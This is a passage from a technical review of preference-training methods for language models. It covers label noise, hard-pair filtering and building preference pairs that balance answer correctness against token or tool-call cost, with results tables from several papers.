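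Selective DPO hurt performance on checkable tasks. On the GSM8K word problems, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after DPO on all pairs and 14.5% after Selective DPO. The other three models scored 0.8 to 6.1 points lower with Selective DPO than with plain DPO. Gao and colleagues blame the loss of difficult mathematical examples and the benchmark's strict answer format, which the Mistral model often ignored. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised Mistral-7B's score to 28.6%.

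Qi and colleagues tested more datasets but found smaller differences. Every column except "All pairs" uses 10% of the data.

| Dataset | Smallest gaps | Random | Selective DPO | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

Training on the examples with the smallest gaps beat training on a random tenth on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 19% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from sampling alone. On Skywork, even a random tenth beat the full dataset, which suggests that the training recipe for the full dataset was not ideal.

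### Do the two results conflict?

The two methods conflict in principle, because they keep opposite ends of nearly the same ranking. The choice of model used to rank the pairs probably doesn't explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues found that different models learn pairs in a similar order, and that a 3B model's ranking was almost as useful for training a 7B model as the 7B model's own. Qi and colleagues tried three ranking models and got similar results with each.

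But the two papers make different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compare the easier half of the data with all of it, while Qi and colleagues compare small subsets of equal size. In the second comparison, Selective DPO used 10% of the pairs, far below the 50% that Gao and colleagues chose for UltraFeedback. They had already warned that too small a share leaves only the simplest examples, so they would expect its poor score there. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as favouring pairs with low reward-model uncertainty, a measure the published method does not use.

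The hardest tenth still beats a random tenth, which is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' position. The argument for this finding is weaker than the result itself. Qi and colleagues reason that DPO's gradient is largest when the gap is 0, but its weight, σ(−βh), keeps growing as the gap becomes more negative. They acknowledge this and leave negative gaps out of their argument as undesirable, yet they rank pairs by the signed gap, which puts the most badly misranked pairs first. If more than a tenth of a dataset has negative gaps, they select only pairs with negative gaps.

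One of their tests suggests that the very hardest examples harm training. They trained reward models on different shares of SHP, a set of 385,000 human preferences, always taking the hardest pairs, those with the smallest gaps, first. The hardest 5% gave an accuracy of 62.8% on the RewardBench test, the hardest 10% gave 70.6% and the whole dataset gave 70.1%. The low score for the hardest 5% is probably not due to a lack of data, since that share contains about 19,000 pairs, and 7,700 pairs from Skywork were enough for 75.9%.

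The results on reasoning also suggest that training only on the hardest pairs and removing them can both hurt. In Qi and colleagues' tests, reward models trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps did worse on the reasoning part of RewardBench than those trained on random pairs for three of the four datasets, including RLHFlow, where they scored 69.9% against 75.6%. Selective DPO, which removes hard pairs, lowered GSM8K scores. Most plausibly, the easiest pairs teach little, the very hardest include many bad ones, and the useful pairs lie between them. The obvious test would be to train only on the middle pairs, which neither paper did.

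### Are the hardest pairs mislabelled?

Gao and colleagues think label errors are not the main problem. They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, and performance still fell when training reached them. But flipping helps only if more than half of those labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong before, 70% are wrong afterwards. The test therefore rules out that most of the labels were wrong, but a smaller share of wrong labels could still do harm. In another test, they flipped only the labels that a reward model disagreed with, which raised DPO's win rate by less than one point.

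The paper's examples suggest that hard pairs harm training partly because the tasks are too demanding and partly because some labels are wrong. In the easiest pairs, the chosen response is short and clear, while the rejected one is childish chatter full of giggles. At the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance starts to decline, the labels are right but the tasks are demanding, such as adding 62,944,725 to 438,869,736,559,012 or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the three hardest pairs, at least two look mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks whether a sentence about World Cup tickets follows from a text. The rejected response is "Yes" and the chosen one is more childish chatter, so the pair rewards the style that the easiest pairs penalise. Performance also fell further on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors, than on the cleaner dataset.

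For correctness pairs, a trainer can tell hard examples from mislabelled ones. An addition problem, for example, has a checkable answer, so a verifier can confirm that a hard pair is correctly labelled. Filtering by validation loss alone would remove that pair along with the mislabelled ones.

### What each loss does with a badly misranked pair

The slope of each loss with respect to the margin determines how strongly a pair pulls on the model:

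DPO: −β × σ(−βh)

IPO: 2 × (h − 1/(2τ))

At β = τ = 0.1, the slopes at a margin of 0 are −0.05 for DPO and −10 for IPO. The table gives the size of each slope relative to its value at a margin of 0.

| Margin h | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.24 | 3, in the opposite direction |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −20 | 1.76 | 5 |
| −100 | 2.00 | 21 |

DPO's pull can at most double, because σ never exceeds 1, while IPO's grows in proportion to the distance from the target, without limit. Common optimisers rescale the gradient as a whole, so the relative strength of the pairs' pulls matters more than their absolute strength. In a batch with a well-learned pair at a margin of 4 and a misranked pair at −20, the misranked pair pulls about twice as hard as the other under DPO and 25 times as hard under IPO.

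This affects correctly labelled pairs too, because all pairs share the model's parameters. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives how each DPO pair changes the margins of the others. As training goes on, the easy pairs lose weight and the hard ones dominate the gradient. If their gradient opposes that of the easy pairs, the easy pairs' margins shrink again. This could explain the decline that Gao and colleagues saw, whether the hard pairs were mislabelled or just too difficult.

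These slopes seem to contradict IPO's reputation for handling noisy labels well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, presents IPO as a method that assumes some noise in the preferences, and *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* describes it as robust to noise in practice. IPO limits how far a wrong label can move a pair, because it stops pushing once the margin reaches 5, but it doesn't limit how hard it pushes before then.

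Margins as low as −20 may be rare under IPO. It keeps the margins on correctly labelled pairs near 5, so a similar pair with a flipped label should have a margin near −5, where the pull is only twice its starting size. DPO lets the margins on correctly labelled pairs grow, which makes very negative margins on flipped pairs more likely. But margins vary a lot between pairs, especially when the loss sums the log-probabilities of long responses, so some pairs will still have margins far below −5 under IPO.

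### What wrong labels do to the best margin

Suppose correct labels would always favour the better response, but a share ε of labels is flipped at random. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* shows that DPO then has a finite best margin, and that IPO's best margin shrinks from 1/(2τ) to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ). Flipped labels thus have the same effect as disagreement between people. With 20% flipped and β = τ = 0.1, the best margins are 13.9 for DPO and 3 for IPO, the same as when 80% of people prefer the better response. With 40% flipped, they are 4.1 and 1. Both losses still rank the responses correctly on average as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong.

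These optima depend on errors averaging out over many labels for the same comparison. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so if that label is flipped, there are no correct labels for the same pair to offset it. The model has to learn the right ranking from other, similar pairs. How well it does so depends on the model and the data, so only experiments can show which loss works better with flipped labels.

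### Experiments with flipped labels

The most direct comparison comes from Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*. They flipped 20% or 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained two models with several losses. One of these, rDPO, corrects for an assumed flip rate ε. If L(h) is the DPO loss, the rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε) × L(h) − ε × L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε)

When the true share of flipped labels is ε, the average of this loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The table gives win rates, judged by GPT-4, with no added flips and with 40% of labels flipped.

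| Model and dataset | DPO | IPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 90.6 → 82.7 | 88.5 → 82.9 | 87.0 → 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Alpaca | 69.8 → 65.8 | 68.7 → 61.7 | 68.5 → 66.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Reddit summaries | 63.0 → 49.6 | 62.0 → 45.2 | 62.4 → 52.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraFeedback | 60.5 → 54.0 | 59.8 → 50.1 | 57.8 → 55.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 51.1 → 44.7 | 51.8 → 49.6 | 49.8 → 49.9 |
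| Llama-2-7B, Reddit summaries | 56.8 → 35.2 | 54.2 → 51.6 | 54.8 → 46.0 |

With 40% of labels flipped, IPO was clearly better than DPO in two cases, clearly worse in three and about equal in one. Its largest advantage was 16 points, with Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, but it did worse than DPO with Mistral-7B on the same data. These results don't support a general rule that IPO is safer on noisy labels. rDPO beat DPO in all six cases at 40% and lost to it in all six without added flips, so it seems worth using only when a trainer knows that many labels are wrong.

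Liang and colleagues propose a loss that, unlike DPO and IPO, reduces the weight of badly misranked pairs. With their recommended setting and β = 0.1, a pair's weight falls to 0.59 of its starting value at a margin of −20 and to 0.25 at −100. For Mistral-7B trained on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the new loss achieved a win rate of 86.3%, compared with 82.7% for DPO. Also removing the 20% of pairs with the highest loss raised the win rate to 88.1%. High loss identified mislabelled pairs better under the new loss than under DPO. In a test on Reddit summaries, flipped pairs made up about 60% of the fifth with the highest loss under the new loss, and about 34% under DPO.

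Estimates of how much label noise hurts DPO vary widely. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on a planning task fell only slightly, from 83.0% to 79.6%, when the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a much larger effect with Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against a model trained on clean labels fell from 50.0% without flips to 34.5% at the highest flip rate. A version that weights pairs by their estimated reliability stayed between 52.8% and 55.1%.

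Random flips are also an imperfect model of real errors, because they hit obvious comparisons as often as close ones, whereas human judges mostly disagree about close ones. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, used more natural errors by letting a small language model label the pairs. They measured how often a reward model scored the trained model's response above the SFT model's. DPO and IPO both averaged 57.9% for a 13B model from the OPT family, and DPO led by 74.8% to 73.7% for Qwen2.5-14B. In a separate check, labels from this kind of annotator agreed with human labels on only 52–57% of pairs, yet models trained on them did about as well as models trained on human labels. Since the measure is so insensitive to label quality, these results are weak evidence about which loss is more robust.

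The same team got better results from a small annotator trained as a reward model, which matched people's choices on 63–69% of pairs. They multiplied each pair's loss by the annotator's confidence, from 0 to 1. Together, these changes improved the averages for DPO, IPO and rDPO on both models. Training on only the 30% of pairs with the highest confidence also beat training on all of them. Like Selective DPO, this approach favours pairs with a clear winner. It made more difference than the choice between DPO and IPO.

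None of these experiments used labels from a verifier, which makes a different kind of error. When a verifier accepts a lucky guess, the chosen and rejected responses both contain bad reasoning, so the pair is closer to a tie than to a reversed preference. IPO would still push the pair's margin to 5, and DPO would push it further. Neither loss can detect the mistake, but checking the reasoning can, as PACE does for its corrected solutions.

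## How are correctness and token cost combined in preference data?

A verifier scores all correct responses to a prompt equally. Token counts can break these ties, and under some ranking rules they can also outweigh correctness.

### Four responses and four ranking rules

Suppose a model gives four responses to the same prompt. Response A is correct and has 120 tokens, B is correct and has 600, C is wrong and has 40, and D is wrong and has 900.

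The simplest rule puts correctness first and uses cost only to break ties. It gives the order A, B, C, D.

A trainer can also combine the two in a single score,

score = correctness − λ × (tokens / 1,000)

where correctness is 1 or 0, and λ is the price of 1,000 tokens in units of one correct answer.

| Response | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2 | Score at λ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, 120 tokens) | 0.88 | 0.76 | −0.80 |
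| B (correct, 600 tokens) | 0.40 | −0.20 | −8.00 |
| C (wrong, 40 tokens) | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.60 |
| D (wrong, 900 tokens) | −0.90 | −1.80 | −13.50 |

A wrong response scores higher than a correct one when it is more than 1,000/λ tokens shorter. C is 560 tokens shorter than B, so it scores higher than B once λ exceeds about 1.8. It is only 80 tokens shorter than A, so λ must exceed 12.5 before it scores higher than A. Much smaller values of λ can favour a wrong response when lengths vary more. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, can give responses to one prompt that differ by thousands of tokens. If the difference can reach 8,000 tokens, the score is sure to rank correct responses above wrong ones only when λ is below 0.125. At that value, the 480-token difference between A and B changes the score by only 0.06.

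Pareto selection avoids choosing a weight λ for token cost. One response dominates another if it is at least as good on both correctness and token cost, and better on at least one. A dominates B and D, and B and C each dominate D. Neither A nor B dominates C, because C is wrong but has a lower token cost. Pareto selection therefore keeps exactly the pairs that the single score ranks the same way at every positive λ.

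With a fixed token budget, a response passes if it is correct and fits within the budget. With a budget of 256 tokens, only A passes, and with 1,024, both A and B pass. With 64, no response passes, so the prompt yields no pairs. The budget is only used to rank the training responses, so the trained model can still exceed it.

| Rule | Pairs (chosen > rejected) |
|---|---|
| Correctness first | A > B, A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D, C > D |
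| Single score, λ = 1 | The same six |
| Single score, λ = 2 | A > B, A > C, A > D, C > B, B > D, C > D |
| Single score, λ = 15 | A > B, C > A, A > D, C > B, B > D, C > D |
| Pareto | A > B, A > D, B > D, C > D |
| Budget of 256 tokens | A > B, A > C, A > D |
| Budget of 1,024 tokens | A > C, A > D, B > C, B > D |

### Which pairs protect accuracy?

A policy that simply favours the shorter response ranks four of the six correctness-first pairs correctly (A over B, A over D, B over D and C over D). It gets A over C and B over C wrong, because C is incorrect but shorter than both A and B. These two pairs therefore do the most to protect accuracy.

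Pareto selection leaves out both A over C and B over C. The single score ranks C above B once λ passes 1.8, and above A once λ passes 12.5. With a budget of 256 tokens, A still ranks above C, but B and C tie. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, A and B both rank above C, but A no longer ranks above B.

At least one well-known recipe also leaves them out. *ChainPrune* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Moonshot built pairs for its model Kimi k1.5. The chosen response is the shortest correct one. The rejected responses are correct ones at least 1.5 times as long, and wrong ones longer than the chosen response. In our example, that gives A over B and A over D. Since the rejected response is always longer, the pairs never discourage wrong answers shorter than the chosen response.

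The mix of pairs also depends on how hard the prompt is. If 10 of 20 samples are correct, they can form 45 cost pairs and 100 correctness pairs. If 19 are correct, they can form 171 cost pairs but only 19 correctness pairs. Without a cap on each type, easy prompts add a disproportionate number of cost pairs to the data. That is partly desirable, since long working is most wasteful on easy prompts, but the model may learn to shorten its working on hard prompts too.

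*Learning When to Reason for Text-to-SQL via SFT and DPO* (2026) uses cost more cautiously. The model turns questions into database queries, with or without written reasoning, and the trainer draws 16 responses of each kind. To discourage needless reasoning, a rule automatically chooses one of the responses without reasoning, but only if all 16 of them are correct, so a single lucky answer is not enough.

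### What happens if shorter always wins?

The opposite extreme ignores correctness and ranks the four responses C, A, B, D. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, tried this with two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and DeepScaleR. They sampled two responses to each training problem in GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems, and always chose the shorter one. This method needs no verifier and very little sampling.

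They trained with SimPO (simple preference optimisation), a variant of DPO that drops the reference model. SimPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, multiplied by β, and aims for the chosen response's score to exceed the rejected response's by a fixed target γ.

Average response length fell by about 30 to 60%, while accuracy fluctuated without a large drop. Most of the saving came from wrong responses, as correct ones became only 10 to 25% shorter. On MATH, wrong and correct responses shrank at similar rates, but the wrong ones were much longer to begin with. Shortening wrong answers is still useful because it lowers the expected number of tokens needed to get a correct one.

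The rule did little damage because short responses were usually right, so responses like C were too rare to dominate the pairs. Before training, DeepScaleR's wrong responses to MATH problems averaged 6,106 tokens and its correct ones 2,460. This gap partly reflects difficulty, since models write longer responses and make more mistakes on hard problems. But Su and colleagues also compared ten responses to each problem. The shortest was correct for over 60% of problems in all four combinations of model and dataset. Accuracy peaked at the shortest response in one combination, the second shortest in two and the fourth shortest in one.

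The rule may be less safe on harder problems. *DAST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used SimPO to train a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill model on pairs of correct responses, preferring the shortest to the longest. On MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.0% as average length dropped from 3,782 tokens to 1,107. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 much harder problems, the model solved 11 instead of 22, and average length fell from 10,955 tokens to 2,580. Cost pairs can therefore reduce accuracy even when the verifier has approved both responses.

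### Letting the preferred length depend on the problem

Shen and colleagues wanted a model to be brief on easy problems without cutting its work short on hard ones. Their method, DAST, gives each problem its own token budget,

budget = p × (average length of the correct responses) + (1 − p) × (maximum length)

where p is the problem's solve rate. The four example responses have p = 0.5, and the correct ones average 360 tokens. With the maximum of 4,096 tokens that the team used for sampling, the budget is 2,228.

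Let d be a response's length minus the budget, divided by the budget. A correct response scores 0.5 − 0.5d, with a minimum of 0.1. A wrong one scores 0.9d − 0.1, with a maximum of −0.1. A scores 0.97, B 0.87, D −0.64 and C −0.98. Any correct response scores higher than any wrong one, but the preference for shorter responses is reversed among wrong ones, so D scores higher than C. The idea is that the model stopped too early if its response is short and wrong.

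The budget also changes how much brevity matters. If every sampled response were correct and the average were still 360 tokens, the budget would be 360, and A would lead B by 0.67 instead of 0.11. DAST discards the pairs with the smallest gaps (15% or 18% of them, depending on the model). For each problem, it keeps at most one pair of correct responses and one pair of wrong ones.

The team removed and added types of pairs to see what each contributed. The table shows results on MATH-500 with the 7-billion-parameter model.

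| Training pairs | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 93.2% | 4,039 |
| Cost pairs only | 90.0% | 1,625 |
| Wrong pairs only, longer one chosen | 94.6% | 4,759 |
| Both (DAST) | 93.6% | 3,309 |
| Both, plus correctness pairs | 93.2% | 3,296 |

Wrong pairs made up less than 9% of the DAST data, about 900 out of 10,295, yet including them doubled the average response length compared with cost pairs alone. The method is evidently sensitive to the mix of pairs, and it is also sensitive to the filter. Without the filter, responses were barely compressed or even became longer, which the team attributes to wrong pairs with very long chosen responses. The team tuned the filter on 100 problems from MATH-500 itself, so the reported results on that test are a little too favourable.

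Correctness pairs may still protect accuracy, even though the last row seems to suggest otherwise. The pairs of wrong responses already make short wrong answers less likely, so the correctness pairs may have had little left to add. A better test would use cost pairs and correctness pairs without the pairs of wrong responses, but the team did not report one.

DAST worked better on the 32B model than on the 7B model. The 32B model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose to 95.8% with 46% fewer tokens, and it solved 23 AIME problems instead of 22 with 36% fewer tokens. The 7B model solved 21 AIME problems instead of 18, but its responses became slightly longer.

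*TokenSqueeze* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) changes which responses are chosen instead of adjusting the scores. It sorts the correct responses to each problem by length and keeps the shortest fraction q = α(1 − p), where p is the problem's solve rate and α is a setting. At α = 1, it keeps the shortest quarter of the correct responses when the solve rate is 0.75, and the shortest three quarters when it is 0.25. Hard problems therefore contribute some longer solutions. The rejected responses are longer wrong ones, so these pairs again do not discourage short wrong answers.

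### When saving one token counts as much as saving a thousand

A preference pair records which response is preferred, but not by how much. Suppose two pairs are ranked by token cost. The chosen and rejected responses have 999 and 1,000 tokens in the first pair, and 1,000 and 2,000 in the second. DPO gives both pairs the same starting weight, 0.5, and IPO gives both the same target margin. A one-token difference is an accident of wording, so a dataset full of pairs like the first teaches the model mostly noise.

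The easiest remedy is to discard pairs that save few tokens. *Think Less, Locally* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pair only if it saves at least 300 tokens. ChainPrune rejects a correct response only if it has at least 1.5 times as many tokens as the chosen one and at least five more reasoning steps. Discarding pairs need not reduce accuracy much. In *Decomposing the Delta* (2026), DPO on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality came within 0.65 points of the 60% accuracy that all 16,500 pairs achieved on hard mathematics problems. However, that study ranked pairs by quality, not length.

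Filtering still treats all the remaining pairs alike. Another approach builds the size of the difference into the loss. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a general form for such losses,

L = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − γ)

where r is the reward implied by the policy and γ is a target for the gap. SimPO uses one γ for every pair. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, make the target grow with the difference in score:

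L = −log σ(βh − Δ), with Δ = α × f(score of chosen − score of rejected)

Here f is any increasing function, and α sets the strength of the offset. This loss uses the probability that the chosen response wins by at least Δ, rather than the probability that it wins at all, assuming random Gumbel noise affects both rewards.

With the single score at λ = 1, α = 1 and f leaving the difference unchanged, the pair A over B has a Δ of 0.48 and a starting weight of 0.62, while A over D has a Δ of 1.78 and a starting weight of 0.86. A pair that differs only by a saving of one token has a Δ of 0.001, so its starting weight is almost exactly 0.5. The offset therefore raises the starting weight of pairs with large differences but barely changes that of pairs with small ones. Later in training, it does reduce the influence of small differences, because a pair with a small offset loses weight sooner as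 its margin grows.

Amini and colleagues tested the offset on sentiment, toxicity and summaries. In the sentiment task, they plotted reward against KL divergence for many runs with GPT-2-large. Runs with an offset made up 66 to 100% of the best trade-offs between the two, depending on the number of preference pairs. The scores in these tasks measure quality directly, so the results provide little evidence about token savings.

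A trainer who wants one token to count for a thousandth of a thousand tokens can multiply each pair's loss by its saving. A squared loss like IPO's offers a neater solution. For a known score, the best policy's margin is the difference in score divided by τ, which can replace IPO's fixed target:

L = (h − (score of chosen − score of rejected)/τ)²

At λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, the target margin is 0.01 for a saving of one token and 10 for a saving of 1,000 tokens. At a margin of 0, the loss gradient is therefore 1,000 times as large for the larger saving. Scaling the target with the saving also removes the conflict between fixed targets in datasets that rank correct responses against each other. The targets for A over B (4.8) and B over C (4.4) add up to the target for A over C (9.2).

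### A length term with the wrong sign

TokenSqueeze puts length into the DPO loss through a ratio. The objective maximises reward minus a KL penalty minus λ log ℓ, where ℓ is the response's length in tokens. Subtracting the length penalty from the reward and repeating the derivation of DPO gives

L = −log σ(βh − λ log(ℓ_rejected / ℓ_chosen))

But the loss printed in the paper has a plus sign before the length term. B is five times as long as A, so at λ = 1 the length term is log 5, or 1.61. The pair's starting weight is then 0.83 with the minus sign but only 0.17 with the plus sign, so the printed loss makes training push less hard on the pair with the larger saving. Zhang and colleagues say the term strengthens the signal for such pairs, which fits only the minus sign.

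The code may not contain the error in the printed formula. The method also adds a supervised loss on the chosen response, which would shorten the model's responses either way. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the released 7B model used 39% fewer tokens than the original on MATH-500 and 23% fewer on AIME 2024. Accuracy fell by 0.7 and 2.1 points, both within the variation between runs.

### Cutting a response where the work is done

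Two complete solutions to a problem may differ in approach, notation and luck as well as length, so comparing them gives only vague information about which tokens were unnecessary. *Don't Think Longer, Think Wisely* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) creates the chosen response by trimming one of the model's own responses.

1. Sample four responses to a problem and split each at phrases such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which mark a change of direction.
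2. After each segment, prompt the model to answer at once, and sample ten short answers.
3. Cut the response at the first point where all ten answers are correct.
4. Add a sentence that announces the end of the reasoning, sample four endings, and keep the shortest correct one.
5. Ask a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, which of the remaining segments add nothing, and remove those that the model can do without.

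In each preference pair, the trimmed response is the chosen one and the longest of the original four responses is the rejected one. If too few of the four are correct, the team applies the same steps to wrong responses, some of which pass through a point where the model could have answered correctly. The team trained two models with SimPO on pairs from 5,000 MATH problems. Each table cell gives accuracy and average tokens.

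| Test | R1-Distill-1.5B before | After | DeepScaleR-1.5B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.1%, 1,383 | 83.9%, 844 | 87.4%, 1,602 | 87.2%, 1,185 |
| MATH | 79.8%, 3,543 | 85.5%, 1,936 | 88.5%, 2,700 | 89.1%, 1,994 |
| AMC 2023 | 58.3%, 5,339 | 70.3%, 3,377 | 76.9%, 4,269 | 77.5%, 3,404 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.4%, 7,359 | 28.0%, 5,877 | 36.7%, 6,455 | 38.3%, 5,743 |

The token savings are convincing, but some of the accuracy gain probably comes from finishing more answers within the token limit rather than from better mathematics. The set-up cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and R1-Distill's AIME responses averaged 7,359 before training, so many must have hit the limit before reaching an answer, which happens less often when responses are shorter. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, Pan and colleagues measured 31.0% on AIME 2024 for the same model without any further training, which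 is higher than the trained model's 28.0%. DeepScaleR, which wrote shorter responses from the start, gained much less accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues' method, LoCo, builds preference pairs in which both responses begin with the same text. It looks for points in a correct solution where the model's confidence is low and has just changed sharply. A larger model, Qwen3-30B, then checks whether the next step only repeats what the solution has already established. If it does, LoCo keeps the text up to that point, samples eight continuations, and marks the shortest correct one as preferred and the original continuation as rejected.

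The shared beginning cancels out of the margin, as it did in the near-identical Countdown pairs that failed. These continuations come from the model itself, though, and differ in whether it goes on or concludes, a choice it actually has to make. The team trained R1-Distill-7B with DPO and compared several ways of making the pairs. The tests allowed up to 32,768 tokens.

| Pairs | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
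|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 90.3%, 6,285 | 50.8%, 13,493 | 37.9%, 15,134 |
| Shortest over longest complete solution | 90.9%, 5,957 | 54.2%, 12,002 | 40.4%, 12,740 |
| Continuations from random points | 88.4%, 3,679 | 48.3%, 7,880 | 38.8%, 9,151 |
| LoCo | 91.6%, 3,663 | 54.2%, 7,364 | 40.4%, 8,291 |

LoCo used 42 to 45% fewer tokens than the original model, while training on pairs of complete solutions reduced token use by 5 to 16%. Training on continuations from random points saved nearly as much as LoCo, so most of the saving seems to come from the shared beginning. Choosing the points carefully may protect accuracy, but the differences in accuracy on AIME are no larger than the usual variation between runs.

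Complete solutions are sometimes more effective training data. In the DAST experiments, training the 7B model on the same kind of pair, with the shortest solution preferred over the longest, cut length on MATH-500 by 53% and lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Those runs used SimPO and different training settings, while the LoCo team used DPO and trained only a small set of added parameters. The advantage of local pairs may therefore depend on the loss and the training settings. Testing this would require comparing both kinds of pair under both losses.

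### ChainPrune and the choice of loss

ChainPrune addresses another weakness of counting tokens. A model can write fewer tokens but break its work into more steps. When Pan and colleagues trained R1-Distill-7B on pairs built by the Kimi rule, the average correct response on MATH-500 shrank from 3,709 tokens to 2,777, but its number of steps rose from 111 to 124.

One method samples 16 solutions per problem and merges them into a tree. Two branches join where their steps mean the same thing and swapping those steps doesn't make the model less certain about the text. The tree can contain a route to the answer that is shorter than any sampled solution.

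The trainer then looks for a correct route with both the fewest tokens and the fewest steps. If none exists, it takes the route with the fewest tokens among those that no other route beats on both counts. Apart from ties, this Pareto rule always picks the correct route with the fewest tokens, because no other correct route can beat it. The number of steps otherwise matters only in the thresholds for rejected responses. Any improvement over the Kimi rule must come from the merged tree, those thresholds or the loss.

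The choice of loss is important. ChainPrune uses DPO with Pang and colleagues' negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. The ChainPrune paper also tests this loss on pairs built by two older rules. The token counts are averages over correct responses only.

| Pairs | Loss | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 54.8%, 7,346 | 92.4%, 3,709 |
| Kimi rule | DPO | 51.3%, 6,144 | 90.4%, 2,777 |
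| Kimi rule | DPO with NLL | 55.8%, 6,077 | 92.8%, 2,373 |
| DAST rule | SimPO | 53.8%, 6,909 | 91.8%, 3,264 |
| DAST rule | DPO with NLL | 58.3%, 6,188 | 92.8%, 2,572 |
| ChainPrune | DPO with NLL | 58.3%, 5,688 | 93.0%, 2,170 |

On the Kimi pairs, adding the NLL term turned a loss of accuracy into a small gain and saved more tokens. This is the cleanest comparison because only the loss changed. On the DAST pairs, the switch from SimPO also brought back the reference model and changed how length enters the loss, so the difference can't all be attributed to the NLL term. The table doesn't compare DPO with SimPO because it has no results for both on the same pairs.

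Plain DPO probably did badly because chosen responses can become less likely along with rejected ones. The team tracked 1,000 pairs during training, and both probabilities fell in 75.4% of them under DPO. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely in only 3.4%. Cost pairs seem especially prone to this because both responses are correct and often contain the same steps.

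Training still shortened responses considerably when the chosen response was the tenth shortest instead of the shortest. The trained model's correct responses on MATH-500 averaged 2,427 tokens, compared with 2,170 when the shortest was chosen and 3,709 for the original model. Accuracy was 92.6% with the tenth shortest and 93.0% with the shortest. A trainer may therefore not need to search hard for the shortest possible solution.

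### Is supervised fine-tuning enough?

If the NLL term produces much of the improvement, a trainer might skip the preference loss and fine-tune on short correct responses. In the ChainPrune experiments, SFT on the responses chosen by the Kimi rule reduced the average length of all MATH-500 responses from 4,621 tokens to 2,717, close to ChainPrune's 2,643. But SFT also lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 90.8%, while ChainPrune raised it to 93.0%.

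In the DAST experiments, the 32B model kept its 94.6% accuracy on MATH-500 and used 37% fewer tokens after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the shortest correct responses. But the 7B model's AIME responses became 23% longer, and it solved 15 problems instead of 18. An and colleagues found that SFT cut R1-Distill-1.5B's token use on MATH by only 10%, while training on their preference pairs cut it by 45%.

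A 2026 master's project at San José State University favoured SFT over DPO, which gave no consistent gain. It tested models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the MathQA mathematics questions, under budgets of 64, 128, 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. DPO came close when the preference pairs came from the same source as the SFT data, but even then it brought no significant improvement to justify generating the pairs. Runs with several random seeds gave similar results.

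These budgets applied when the models were tested, which is different from ranking the training responses by cost. Some of the project's pairs came from Math-Step-DPO-10K, a public dataset built to teach models to prefer correct steps to mistaken ones. Such pairs can improve reasoning, but they don't reward a model for finishing within 64 tokens.

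## Can preference pairs teach a model to spend tool calls well?

A model with tools writes some reasoning and a call, a program runs the call and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there until it answers. The full record is called a trajectory. For the Countdown prompt with 44, 19 and 35, a model might have Python compute (44 − 35) × 19, get 171, then try 19 + 35 + 44, get 98, and answer. In another trajectory, it might try the right sum first. Both trajectories end in a correct answer, so a trainer can make a cost pair from them by counting calls instead of tokens and applying the same ranking rules. But the model didn't write the tool results, and the loss has to allow for that.

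### Leaving the tool's text out of the loss

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual rule, which is to train on the model's reasoning, tool calls and final answer, and to mask tool results and retrieved passages. Masked text stays in the context, so the model can still use it, but its tokens don't count towards the log-probability of the response.

Without the mask, DPO can lower its loss in useless ways. If the rejected trajectory contains the extra call that returned 171, the margin grows when the model gives a lower probability to 171 as the value of (44 − 35) × 19, even though 171 is correct. Reinforcement learning has the same problem. When *Tool-Star* (2025) removed the mask while training a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools, the reward quickly collapsed to −1.

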